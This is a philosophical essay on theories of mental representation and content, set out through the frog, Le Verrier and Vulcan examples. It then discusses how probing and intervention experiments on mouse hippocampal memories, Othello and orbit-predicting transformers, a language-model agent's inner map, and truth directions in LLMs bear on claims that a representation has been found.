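We can easily distinguish Le Verrier from his duplicate by causes, since each man was in causal contact with only one of the two planets. Hilary Putnam made a similar point about water. Suppose a distant planet's lakes and taps contain a clear, drinkable liquid with a different chemical composition from water. People there call it "water", and most of them would describe it just as we describe water, but their thoughts are about that liquid, not about water. Putnam and Saul Kripke proposed that their thoughts and ours are about different substances because different substances caused them.

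On the simplest causal theory of content, R represents that an F is present if and only if the presence of an F causes every occurrence of R. Because pellets sometimes cause the frog's R, R can represent at most that a fly or a pellet is present. Anything else that causes R must be added to this content too, so R never misrepresents anything. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, Papineau calls this problem "disjunctivitis" and observes that it also arises for desires. If a desire were for whatever it brings about, we would desire all the unintended consequences of what we do.

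The theory also has trouble explaining why R is not about the pattern on the retina. Flies and pellets both cause R by way of that pattern, so the pattern meets the theory's condition better than either of them. Appealing to correlation instead does not help, because R correlates more closely with the retinal pattern than with flies. Similarly, Shea says that a person's belief that there is milk in the fridge is better evidence that the person has been thinking about food than that there is any milk.

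To explain how a representation can be wrong, Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. In his terminology, a state R *indicates* a condition if the condition obtains and, given certain background conditions, the probability that it obtains when R occurs is 1. A state therefore cannot indicate a condition that does not obtain, but it can have the *function* of indicating it, just as a smoke alarm still has the function of indicating smoke when steam from a shower sets it off.

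Fred Dretske saw a problem with his own theory that an inner state is about whatever it has the function of indicating. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into sediment where there is little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. Whether the magnets have misrepresented anything depends on how we describe their function. If it is to indicate where there is little oxygen, they have misrepresented the water above, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked correctly.

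In 1986, Dretske required that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. If it can always learn another, its state can't represent just a fixed list of nearby signals. That might work for Le Verrier, who could learn about Neptune from Uranus's motion, from a letter or through a telescope. But our frog has only one way of detecting flies. Requiring learning also seems to rule out representations by innate senses, and Dretske later dropped it as a general condition.

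### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor wanted to solve the disjunction problem without functions. Suppose that Joan sees a small fox in poor light and thinks that it is a cat. Foxes can cause her cat-thoughts, but apparently only because cats do. If cats stopped causing these thoughts, a fox that looked like a cat would no longer cause them. If foxes stopped causing them, perhaps because Joan learned to recognise foxes, cats would go on doing so. Fodor turned this into a condition. An inner state represents Fs if

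1. it is a law that Fs cause the state, and
2. anything else that causes the state does so only because Fs do, while Fs do not depend on it in this way.

This proposal is ingenious and gives Joan's thought the right content, but it works less well for the frog. Flies and pellets both cause R because they are small, dark and moving, so neither causal link depends on the other. If anything, both depend on the law that small, dark, moving things cause R. Fodor was willing to say that R represents small, dark, moving things, which means that the frog is not mistaken about the pellet.

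Retinal patterns pose a harder problem. Small, dark, moving things cause R only because certain retinal patterns do, and those patterns would still cause R if we produced them with a beam of light. Fodor's condition therefore seems to imply that R represents the retinal pattern. Fodor replied, much as Dretske did, that thoughts like Joan's don't depend on any definite set of retinal patterns, because there is no limit to the ways someone can find out that a cat is present. Again, this reply helps somewhat with people's thoughts, but not with frogs' inner states.

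We can also ask why Joan's fox-caused thoughts depend on her cat-caused ones. The obvious answer, that she mistakes the fox for a cat, is circular because it relies on her thought being about cats, and the dependence was supposed to explain what her thought is about.

### What the state is for

According to teleosemantic theories, content depends on functions, which depend on history. Roughly, on Karen Neander's account, an organ's function is to do what earlier organs of its type did that led natural selection to preserve the type. An organ can have a function that it fails to perform. For instance, a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin. Likewise, R could have the function of occurring when there is a fly, but sometimes occur when there isn't one.

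Ruth Millikan thinks of a representation as a message between a mechanism that produces it and another that uses it. In the frog, the visual system produces R and the system that controls the tongue uses it. R represents whatever condition has to hold for the tongue system to do its job in the way that led natural selection to preserve such systems. That job is to feed the frog, which required food to be in the right place. So R represents frog food, and the frog is mistaken about the pellet.

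Millikan also has a good answer to the distality problem. Light and retinal images don't feed a frog, so the frog's ancestors would have starved if R had occurred with the right retinal pattern but nothing edible had been in front of them.

Paul Pietroski objected with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an inner state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to see the rising sun. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and natural selection favours the mutation for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf, not the presence of red. Yet a kimu might never have seen a snorf, and would eagerly join a crowd of them if someone planted a red flag in the middle. Millikan and Shea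 both accept the result, and Shea suggests that we resist it because we imagine the kimu consciously seeing red.

Neander agrees with Pietroski about the kimu. She holds that a sensory state represents what the sensory system has the function of responding to. A frog's visual system can respond to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, so natural selection cannot have favoured it for responding to nutritional value. R therefore represents something small, dark and moving. On her theory, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet is not making a mistake, but a frog with a damaged thalamus misrepresents the experimenter's hand or its own legs when it tries to catch them.

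To explain why an inner state is about an object rather than the light the object casts on the retina, Neander adds a condition about means and ends. Natural selection favoured responding to certain patterns of light as a means of responding to small, dark, moving things, and not the reverse. This seems true, although some critics doubt that the condition fits the rest of her theory. Peter Schulte proposes a version that relies on constancy mechanisms, which let us see a person walking away as staying the same size while the retinal image shrinks. Garson objects that the core of this proposal is just a more restrictive version of Dretske's, and that Schulte gives no argument for the restriction.

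Philosophers have proposed other contents for R. Nicholas Agar suggests small, dark, moving frog food. Manolo Martínez suggests a fly, because the natural kind *fly* explains why smallness, darkness and nutritiousness so often go together. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* defends a similar answer. Shea replies with the example of a frog that lays its eggs in small pools, which are nearly always inside pitcher plants. The plants explain why the features the frog looks for go together, but the frog needs water, and a pool somewhere else would do just as well.

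Intuition seems unlikely to settle this. Neander's answer is probably more useful for explaining how a frog's visual system works. But suppose the frog moves to a pond surrounded by small, dark, inedible things. On Neander's theory, its visual states would all be correct, so we could not explain its failure to feed itself by saying that it misrepresents these things as food. That seems a real weakness in the theory. The dispute makes little difference to the veridical-belief objection, though, because flies, food and small dark things are all outside the frog.

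### From frogs to beliefs

Papineau's theory is better suited to Le Verrier because it starts from desires. A desire is for the effect it has the biological purpose of producing. A belief's truth condition is then, roughly, the condition that guarantees actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires behind them. When someone who wants food goes to the fridge because of a belief, that belief is true if there is food in the fridge.

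Nobody acts on just one belief, and an action can succeed even when one of the person's beliefs is false. Le Verrier wanted Galle to find the planet, and Galle found it even though Le Verrier was wrong about its distance, because the letter's success depended on the planet's direction. To learn what would make his belief about the distance true, we would have to consider other actions it might have led to, such as estimating how long the planet takes to orbit the Sun. Papineau therefore applies the theory to whole sets of beliefs, and finds the truth condition of a single belief by comparing the sets that contain it.

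Some beliefs may be biologically useful because they are false. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, Papineau considers a soldier who believes that he will not be injured. Natural selection might have disposed people to believe this before any battle, however dangerous, so that they would not flinch. This might suggest that the belief represents only that there is a battle to be fought. Papineau answers that preventing flinching is a special purpose, which some beliefs have in addition to the normal purpose of helping us satisfy our desires. A coward who wants above all to avoid a scratch will be disappointed if he fights and the belief is false, so its normal purpose still connects it to his not being injured. This answer seems reasonable, but it depends on being able to tell a belief's normal purpose from its special ones.

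The best-known objection to teleosemantics is a thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson. The duplicate, Swampman, would talk philosophy with Davidson's friends, and they would notice nothing odd. But he has no evolutionary history, so on the usual teleosemantic theories his inner states have no functions and he isn't thinking about anything. Millikan and Neander accept this and say that our intuitions about Swampman are wrong, just as someone in 1700 might have had the wrong intuition about whether water could be anything other than H₂O. Shea weakens the objection by counting recent learning as history, so Swampman would soon begin to acquire representations as he dealt with his surroundings.

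### Inference

According to inferential role theories, a concept has its content because of the inferences that lead to it and from it. For example, someone has the concept of a dog partly because she infers that something is a dog from its bark and fur, and infers from its being a dog that it might bite.

R only triggers a tongue dart and plays no part in inferences, so the theory gives it little or no content. That may be the right result for a frog, but the disjunction problem also arises for Joan. She is disposed to infer that there is a cat when she sees a certain kind of fox. If all her inferences help to fix the content of her thought, this one does too, and it is no longer clear that she is making a mistake. Any change in her other beliefs might also change the content of every concept she has. Philosophers have tried to pick out a smaller set of inferences that fix content, but Shea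 thinks they have had little success, except perhaps with logical words like "and".

Inferences relate one inner state to another, so they cannot by themselves connect those states to things in the world. Le Verrier and his duplicate would have made all the same inferences, but about different planets. Inferential role may explain how thinking of Venus as Hesperus differs from thinking of it as Phosphorus, but something else has to connect both thoughts to Venus.

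### Functions with correlations

Shea combines several of these ideas. He begins with what he calls *task functions*. An outcome is a task function of a system, roughly, if the system produces it reliably in a range of circumstances and has come to do so through natural selection, learning, contributing to its own survival, or deliberate design. Catching flies is a task function of the frog. Shea then asks which correlations explain how the system does this. He offers the following as a sufficient condition:

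A component R represents C if R correlates with C and this correlation plays an *unmediated* role in explaining how the system performs its task functions.

R's correlation with small dark things helps explain how the frog catches flies only if we add that small dark things are often flies. Its correlation with the retinal pattern also helps only because the pattern correlates with flies. R's correlation with flies needs no such addition, so the explanation it gives is unmediated. R therefore represents a fly at a certain place, even though it may correlate more closely with the retinal pattern, and the frog is mistaken about the pellet.

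Shea offers a parallel condition for structural correspondences, which covers the rat and its routes. He admits that his theory does not determine whether R represents a fly or a nutritious flying object, and says that R represents something "flyish". He sees no reason to expect anything more definite from such a simple animal.

This seems to be the best account for the frog, because a single condition explains both why the pellet is an error and why the frog's state isn't about its retina. But Shea sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious states. He opens the book with a remark by the philosopher Martin Davies, who thinks that "huffing and puffing with correlation and function" might explain simpler states but is unlikely to explain beliefs.

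### Flies, pellets and Vulcan

On the split view, true beliefs are about the world and false ones are about representations, so a belief's content depends on whether it is true. Anyone who rejects that view will want R to have the same content whether a fly or a pellet is present. The theories differ over whether it does, and even more over thoughts about Vulcan.

| Theory | Does R have the same content for a fly and a pellet? | What could give a thought about Vulcan its content? |
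|---|---|---|
| Structural correspondence | Yes, but it may fit both equally well | A place in a larger structure, most of which matches the solar system |
| Simple causal theory | Yes, but only because it covers both | Nothing, since Vulcan never caused anything |
| Dretske | Yes, if R has the function of indicating flies | Functions of the thought's parts |
| Fodor | Yes: a small dark moving thing | A law about what such a planet would cause |
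| Teleosemantics | Yes: food, or a small dark moving thing | Functions of the thought's parts |
| Inferential role | R has little or no content | The inferences Le Verrier made about it |
| Shea | Yes: something flyish | The theory does not cover it |

Theories that appeal to functions give the most satisfying account of the fly and the pellet. R has the same content in both cases because of what R is for, and whether it is correct depends on what is in front of the frog. So we don't have to say that the frog represents a fly when it is right and something in its own head when it is wrong. The content is also general. R is correct only if there is some fly or some food in a certain place, so it can have this content even when, as with the pellet, there is no particular fly for it to be about.

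Vulcan, the small planet Le Verrier proposed to explain the advance of Mercury's perihelion, is a harder case. If a thought were about whatever caused it, his thoughts of Vulcan would have been about whatever makes the perihelion advance. According to Einstein, that is the way gravity works near the Sun, but Le Verrier was thinking of a planet. Vulcan never existed, so it also cannot have helped anyone's ancestors survive, and Christopher Peacocke has argued that teleological theories cannot deal with such contents.

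A natural reply is that we build complicated thoughts out of simpler concepts, as Papineau argues in response to a related problem about beliefs. Le Verrier had the concepts of a planet, an orbit, Mercury, and being inside something. If each of these concepts gets its content from something real, he could combine them into the thought of a planet inside Mercury's orbit, whether or not there is one. This fits well with Russell's analysis of "Vulcan" as a description, and it doesn't require an inner object to stand in for the planet.

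The reply still assumes that we can explain the simpler concepts, and nobody has done so in much detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy admits that no naturalistic theory has yet made perfectly clear how we think about democracy, quarks "or even carburetors". Millikan suggests that new states can inherit functions from the mechanisms that produce them. For example, an octopus may match a particular patch of seabed with a pattern it has never displayed before, but the pattern still has the function of hiding it there, because that is what the mechanism that produced the pattern is for. Perhaps our mechanisms for learning concepts work in a similar way, although the octopus example falls far short of explaining how we could acquire a concept like that of an orbit.

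### The hard problem of content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin doubt that any of these theories explains content. They argue that one thing can vary with another without representing it. A tree's rings vary with its age, but they aren't true or false. The hard problem of content, as Hutto and Myin call it, is to explain how to get from such correlations to anything that can be true or false.

They think adding functions does not solve the problem. Evolution may explain why a frog's tongue dart is aimed at flies, and why the frog fails when it gets a pellet, but they think a response can be aimed at something without representing it *as* being any particular way. They conclude that simple minds work without content, and that content arose with language and shared social practices. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* describes their position as the view that cognition does not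 always depend on manipulating representations with content. That is compatible with Le Verrier having had beliefs about Neptune.

The objection has some force in the frog's case. If we know that R causes a tongue dart, that it usually occurs when there is a fly, and that this is why frogs have it, we may learn little more by adding that R represents a fly. Tyler Burge makes a related complaint that teleosemantic theories attribute representations to plants and bacteria, where doing so explains nothing.

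A defender could say that a state has a correctness condition if its correctness explains why behaviour succeeds and its incorrectness explains why behaviour fails, and that asking for more is unfair. This reply is stronger when a creature combines several inner states to decide what to do, as the rat seems to when it chooses a route. We then need to say what each state contributes, which is difficult if we mention only the goal of the final behaviour.

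### Is content only a gloss?

Noam Chomsky and Frances Egan accept that scientists talk about representations, but deny that content is part of the scientists' theories. Chomsky's example is a person in an experiment who sees a rotating cube when there are only flashes on a screen. A theory of vision describes how the visual system gets from the flashes to a certain inner state. We may call this state a representation of a cube, but Chomsky thinks this is just an informal way of identifying it, and that scientists don't need to determine what the state is really about or whether it is mistaken.

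Egan develops this idea in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), which Orlandi (2026) describes in a review as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism. We can match the physical states of an adding machine with numbers so that, whenever two states go in, the state that comes out matches their sum. We can then say that the states represent numbers, but Egan thinks there is little point in asking whether they really do. Saying that they represent numbers just follows from describing the machine as an adder.

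An early stage of a visual system takes in the intensity of light at different points and computes how quickly it changes between them, which helps with finding the edges of objects. A full theory also describes the creature's normal surroundings, including which features of the world go with which inner states. According to Egan, the mechanism and the surroundings together explain how the creature sees. When scientists add that a state represents an edge, they are providing a gloss, which is useful because it connects the theory with the ability they set out to explain and lets them distinguish the system's accurate performances from its mistakes. But the same kind of state could have had a different content or none.

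The frog's indeterminate content is not a problem on this view. Replying to a reader of her summary of the book, Egan says that a theorist may interpret the frog's state as meaning *fly*, *food* or *small dark moving thing*, depending on whether the aim is to explain the frog's ecological niche, its survival or how its prey-catching mechanism works. The reader objected that scientists have already described the frog in intentional terms when they set out to explain how it catches prey. Egan answered that what they want to explain can be intentional even if the explanation is not. That seems right, but it leaves open what makes the description of the ability true.

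Several philosophers have questioned whether Egan's view is stable. Egan thinks that vehicles are real and only their contents depend on our purposes, and Mace and Roskies call these claims "uneasy bedfellows" in the title of their commentary. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, points to cases in which it is indeterminate what a physical system is computing. If our purposes must also settle what the system computes, less of the theory is independent of them than Egan supposes. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*, argues that content is explanatory in neuroscience, against what Heemskerk describes as treating it as a way of marketing one's research.

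Egan also argues that Shea's theory contains a pragmatic element he has not recognised, and that it leaves content with nothing to explain. Shea has published a reply. In the book, he had already said that he relies on causal explanation, and that facts about what causally explains what do not depend on anyone's interests. He adds that if they do, every science has the same problem.

Georges Rey is sympathetic to Chomsky's linguistics but argues that it cannot do without content. People hear a "p" as the same sound in different words and from different speakers, although the sound waves vary and may have nothing in common that would explain this. Rey thinks that, strictly speaking, there are no phonemes in the air, and that the sounds are grouped together because hearers represent them as the same phoneme. If so, a theory of hearing can't replace "represents a phoneme" with a correlation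 between an inner state and something in the surroundings, because there is nothing suitable for the state to correlate with.

This is a good reply to anyone who hopes that facts about the environment can always take the place of content. It doesn't quite refute Egan, who could say that the theory groups the inner states by their role in computations, and that we describe them as representing phonemes for convenience. But as with Vulcan, we seem to need a content to say what the inner states have in common, and no object could supply it.

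A more general difficulty is that purposes are themselves about things. In *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, Neander (2015) argues that, under scrutiny, content pragmatism risks turning into one of its rivals: dualism about content, eliminativism about it, or a naturalistic explanation of it. This might happen through the regress that Kriegel raised about interpretations. If a frog's state has content only relative to a scientist's purposes, those purposes need content too, and to stop the regress we need a theory of how some states get their content in another way.

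Treating content as a gloss is more convincing for a frog than for Le Verrier. A biologist's interests may well decide whether we call R a representation of food or of a small dark thing, and this seems to leave out no fact about the frog. But Le Verrier was wrong about Neptune's distance in 1846, whether or not anyone had a use for saying so.

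## What do experiments show when they find a representation in a brain or a neural network?

Neuroscientists and computer scientists often report that they have found a representation of a place, a memory or a game board, usually without choosing between theories of content. We can still judge their reports if there are tests that most of the theories would accept. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three for artificial neural networks, and they suit brains about as well. Roughly, a state represents a property if

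1. it carries information about the property (the information test),
2. the system uses this information to do its task (the use test), and
3. it could be wrong about the property (the error test).

Harding treats these as building blocks that different theories can fill in, not as a definition.

Le Verrier's letter to Galle shows that something can pass one of the tests and fail another. His handwriting may have carried information about how tired he was, but Galle didn't use it. Galle did use the position given in the letter, and if Le Verrier had got it badly wrong, Galle would have searched the wrong part of the sky. The letter's figure for the planet's distance was too high, but correcting it would have made no difference that night, because Galle needed only the direction.

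The use test is too easy to pass if it requires only that a state carry information and have effects. The philosopher William Ramsey uses a gun's firing pin as an example. The pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, so its movement carries information about the trigger, and the gun would not fire without it. But calling the pin a representation doesn't help us understand the gun. Ramsey therefore says that anyone who posits a representation must explain what it does *as* a representation, and he thinks many supposed representations are only relays, like the pin. A map can meet this requirement, because someone planning a route uses it in place of the ground, and we could not explain how it helps without mentioning what it is a map of.

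### Reading a state and changing it

An artificial neural network processes its input in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers use probing to find out what information the activations carry. They run the network on many inputs, each labeled for some property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. They then train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activations alone, and test it on new inputs.

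If the probe succeeds, the activations pass the information test. Let Z be the property and h the activations. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before we see the activations and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. On average, the probe's error on new inputs (measured as cross-entropy) cannot be lower than H(Z | h). So if the error is well below H(Z), the activations must carry information about the property.

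Successful probing does not show that the network uses this information. Researchers add the probe from outside, and the network may contain nothing that does the same job. A powerful probe may also compute the property rather than read it from the activations. If the activations stored only the digits to be added, for example, a probe could learn to compute their sum. Researchers often prefer linear probes for this reason, since these can only compute a weighted sum of the activations. But the network may not use information even when it is very easy to read.

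To apply the use test, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens. Harding proposes removing the information about one property while leaving the rest alone, then checking whether the network gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a language model has to continue "the man with the children", and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If we erase the information that the subject is singular, the two should become about equally likely. If the model switches to "was" instead, the edit has probably damaged something else.

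The error test requires a different edit. Harding imagines a model that wrongly classes "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because one of its states marks "waltzes" as a verb. We could change that state so that it marks the word as a noun. If the model then accepts the sentence, we have evidence that the state was wrong and that this explains the mistake.

Such edits are hard to make without changing information about other properties, because the same activations carry information about many properties. Harding suggests training further probes to check for these side effects, but nobody can check every property.

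Harding's tests are relative to a task, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation less general. For instance, it would be odd to say that the letter's figure for Neptune's distance represented a distance only for readers who had a use for it. A reasonable response is to treat failure on one task as weak evidence that a state represents nothing, and success as much stronger evidence that it represents something.

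The same paper rejects the error test because representation and misrepresentation, it argues, do not explain anything by themselves. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), whose criteria are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, finds the test redundant for its purposes. We can call a state a representation without ever catching it being wrong, but it must be possible for the state to be wrong. Otherwise, we would have to say that the frog is right about every pellet. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that a state cannot be wrong about the information it carries in Dretske's sense.

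### Fear of the wrong box

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that certain cells in a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, fire when the rat is in a particular place. These place cells pass the information test, since a researcher who records enough of them can work out where the rat is. There is also some evidence that animals use this information. In 2020 Nick Robinson and colleagues stimulated a small number of place cells in mice that were moving through a virtual environment. When they stimulated cells that normally fired where the mice got a reward, the mice tended to lick for it in other places. The cells may have misrepresented where the mice were, or stimulating them may have reminded the mice of the reward.

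In *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013) describe an experiment that bears more directly on whether true and false states can share a vehicle. They used mice with a genetic switch that turns on in recently active neurons, and injected a virus that made those neurons produce a light-sensitive protein. A drug in the mice's food kept the switch off. They withdrew the drug while a mouse explored box A, so that the cells active there would be tagged. The next day they put the mouse in a different box, B, and shocked its feet while shining light into its dentate gyrus, a region of the hippocampus, to make the tagged cells fire again.

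Mice freeze when they are afraid. The eight mice in this group had never received a shock in box A, but when they returned there without light stimulation, they froze significantly more than before. In a new box, C, they froze no more than usual. Six control mice, whose tagged cells did not respond to light, showed no such increase in box A.

A second round of the experiment used 11 mice and two control groups of 12 and nine. This time the mice explored both A and C before the shocks, but the light reactivated only the cells from A. Again they froze more in A but not in C. When the researchers tagged the cells from C instead, the mice came to fear C and not A, so the light had not simply made them nervous.

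The choice of region mattered. In the dentate gyrus, only about 1% of the cells active in A and C overlapped, no more than expected by chance. In CA1, another part of the hippocampus, the overlap was about 30%, and reactivating the tagged cells produced no false memory. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that in CA1 the timing of activity may matter more than which cells are active.

The tagged cells pass the information test, because a second visit to A activated many of the same cells. They also seem to pass the use test, because reactivating them changed which box the mice feared. The error test is harder to apply. The cells from A fired while the mouse was in B, but this was not necessarily a mistake, since a person in London can think about Paris without making one. The clearer error came later, when the mice behaved in A as if they had been shocked there.

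Even so, the experiment challenges the view that true states are about the world and false ones are about representations. The same cells fired when a mouse was in A and when it was in B under the light. If those cells had represented A only when the mouse was there, it is hard to see why activating them in B would have made the mouse afraid of A in particular. The false memory also seems to have been about a box rather than a representation in the hippocampus, because the mice acted on it by avoiding a place. In another test, eight mice could move between two chambers, and they kept away from the one represented by the cells the researchers had reactivated during the shocks.

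Ramirez and colleagues also compared true and false recall directly. Mice returning to B, where they really had received shocks, and mice returning to A both had more active cells in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, than mice in a neutral box. Each group had six mice. This suggests that true and false fear work in similar ways, but the researchers counted active cells in different animals, so the result does not show that the same cells carried both memories.

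*The search for a hippocampal engram* gives a rival account of what the light does. Discussing an earlier experiment that stimulated such cells, it argues that the light probably evokes a representation of the box, while the link between the box and the shock may lie elsewhere in the brain. It compares this to stimulating an animal's retina just as the box would. The animal would presumably be afraid, but nobody would conclude that its memory was in its retina.

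The argument against the split view needs only a representation of the box. But the comparison with the retina also suggests that firing the tagged cells may activate whatever represents A, even if those cells don't represent it themselves. An intervention can show that a state is part of the chain that leads to behaviour without showing which part of the chain has the content.

*Role of Immediate-Early Genes in Synaptic Plasticity and Neuronal Ensembles* also questions whether artificial reactivation has the same content as natural recall. A similar study that Ramirez and colleagues discuss gives some reason for caution. Researchers used a drug to reactivate tagged cells throughout the forebrain, and the mice later showed the fear only when they were in the box while the drug reactivated those cells. However, *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*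 reports a result similar to the one in the dentate gyrus. Researchers tagged cells in 17-day-old mice and reactivated them during shocks at 63 days, and the mice then feared the box they had explored in infancy. According to *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, the main principles in this field come almost entirely from studies of unpleasant memories, so we know less about whether other memories work the same way.

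### The Othello board

Artificial networks are much easier to edit than brains, since researchers can read and change every activation. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict moves in Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's pieces by surrounding them. They trained it only on lists of moves, without showing it the board or the rules. Yet a probe could predict from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white, with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for an untrained network.

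Li and colleagues then changed the activations so that the probe would decode a different board. The network's predictions mostly changed to moves that would be legal on the new board. Measured against that board, its predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. This is good evidence that the network uses its internal board state to predict moves. It also suggests that this state can be wrong, since after the edit it no longer matched the actual game, and the network predicted moves for the wrong board.

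A network trained to predict legal Othello moves may represent less than the whole board. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained Othello networks further to output the board itself. The networks' boards were often wrong, but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. To predict legal moves, a network needs to track only what makes moves legal, and two different boards can be alike in that respect.

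Vafa and colleagues also tested whether networks rely on the board when they learn something new. They randomly labeled each board 0 or 1 and trained a network on a few examples. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two games that lead to the same board, and often different answers for games that lead to different boards. On scales where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second. A transformer with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made the network more likely to use the board.

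This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that their network used a board-like state to predict moves. A network may be able to use a state for one task without using it for another.

Around the same time, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that linear probes could read the locations of places, and the dates of people and events, from the activations of language models. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain this information, though many people took the result as evidence that the models contain maps of the world. Place names that occur in similar sentences often belong to places near one another, so activations that reflect how we use the names will also reflect geography to some extent. To show that a model uses a map, one would have to change a city's location as encoded in the activations and find that the model's answers about distances and directions changed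 to match.

### Orbits without Newton

Le Verrier predicted where Neptune would be by applying Newton's law of gravity. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that predicts planetary orbits does something similar. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

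They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses and the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The network did poorly, even after seeing the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system. Vafa and colleagues then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. For one sample of solar systems, the program came up with

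F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which makes no physical sense and leaves out the distance altogether. It found a different formula for each of five samples. When they gave a model the true masses, velocities and positions instead, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

The network therefore seems to fail the use test for Newtonian forces, at least when the test is whether it applies them to new problems. Something in the network might still represent planets or their positions. Kepler could predict orbits very well from their shapes before anyone knew the law of gravity, and a network might do the same.

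Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, give some evidence for this. They thought the earlier network had performed poorly partly because it received positions as thousands of separate symbols, with nothing to show which were close together. They used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network received.

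| Past positions available | How well a linear probe reads the force (R²) | How well it reads the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

R² measures how much of the variation in a quantity the probe accounts for, with 1 being perfect. Liu and colleagues conclude that the network given a short history uses Newton's approach and the one given a long history uses Kepler's. This explanation of the pattern is natural and fits the mathematics, since two successive positions are enough to calculate the next one from Newton's law.

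But they used only probes, which apply only the information test. Both networks carry a lot of information about both quantities, so we can't infer which one a network calculates with from a difference between 0.9 and 0.999. As Vafa and colleagues observe, when several descriptions of a situation are all readable from a network, probes can't distinguish the one it uses. They could have tested whether the short-view network calculates with the force by changing its internal representation of the force and checking whether the predicted orbit bends as it should.

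### An agent and its map

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for an inner map in GPT-OSS-20B, a downloadable language model from OpenAI. They gave the model a text grid showing the walls, its own position and a goal, which it had to reach one step at a time. They trained probes to predict what was in each cell from the model's activations.

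The best probes got about 70% of cells right, and up to 75.7% on 11 by 11 grids, where linear probes got only 39.1%. The resulting maps usually marked the right cells for the agent and the goal, but they also marked neighbouring cells and showed walls poorly. Even on the largest grids, the best guess for the position of the agent or the goal was on average less than two steps off.

When the agent took a step that was wrong on the real grid, that step was right on the decoded map 57.9% of the time. We would expect this if the agent was acting sensibly on an inaccurate map, as Le Verrier acted sensibly when he searched for Vulcan. If so, the map would pass the error test.

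But there are reasons to doubt this. The agent has only four possible steps, and on an open grid two of them are often equally good, so a wrong step will fairly often fit an inaccurate map by chance. The agent's steps also agreed better with the real grid (about 87% on average) than with the decoded map (82.5%), which would be odd if the map guided it. Arghal and colleagues reply that the agent's position on the map is a spread of possibilities, and that the decoded map explains more of the steps if one allows several candidate positions. But allowing more candidates also makes it easier for any step to count as right.

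Their attempts to edit the activations were less successful. Substituting activations from a grid with the agent or the goal in a different place changed the agent's choices only when they did it in every layer at once, and either where the network processes the grid or just before it outputs a step. Edits to a single layer, at the kind of position where the probes had found the map, had no effect. The map may be spread across many layers. Alternatively, the model may keep using the text of the grid, which remains in its input throughout, and the map the probes found may be a by-product.

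Probes could also decode the agent's coming steps. They predicted the next step 41.5% of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Meanwhile, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%. Perhaps the model uses the map less once it has worked out the agent's steps. But if the probes are detecting a by-product that the model doesn't use, the drop could just be information about the grid fading as the model processes other text.

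### Is there a marker of truth?

Several groups have looked for a direction in a language model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. They usually measure success by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

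In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on every layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". The probes were nearly perfect from the fourth layer onwards. But on statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0.

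Poulis and colleagues conclude that the early layers may reflect surface features of a sentence. One such feature, whether the city and the country belong together, would explain the result. When they do belong together, a statement without "not" is true and a statement with "not" is false. A researcher who had tested only statements without "not" could easily have concluded that the early layers represent truth. In the middle layers, the probes work for both kinds of statement, but they generalise much less well to statements that require the model to count or do arithmetic.

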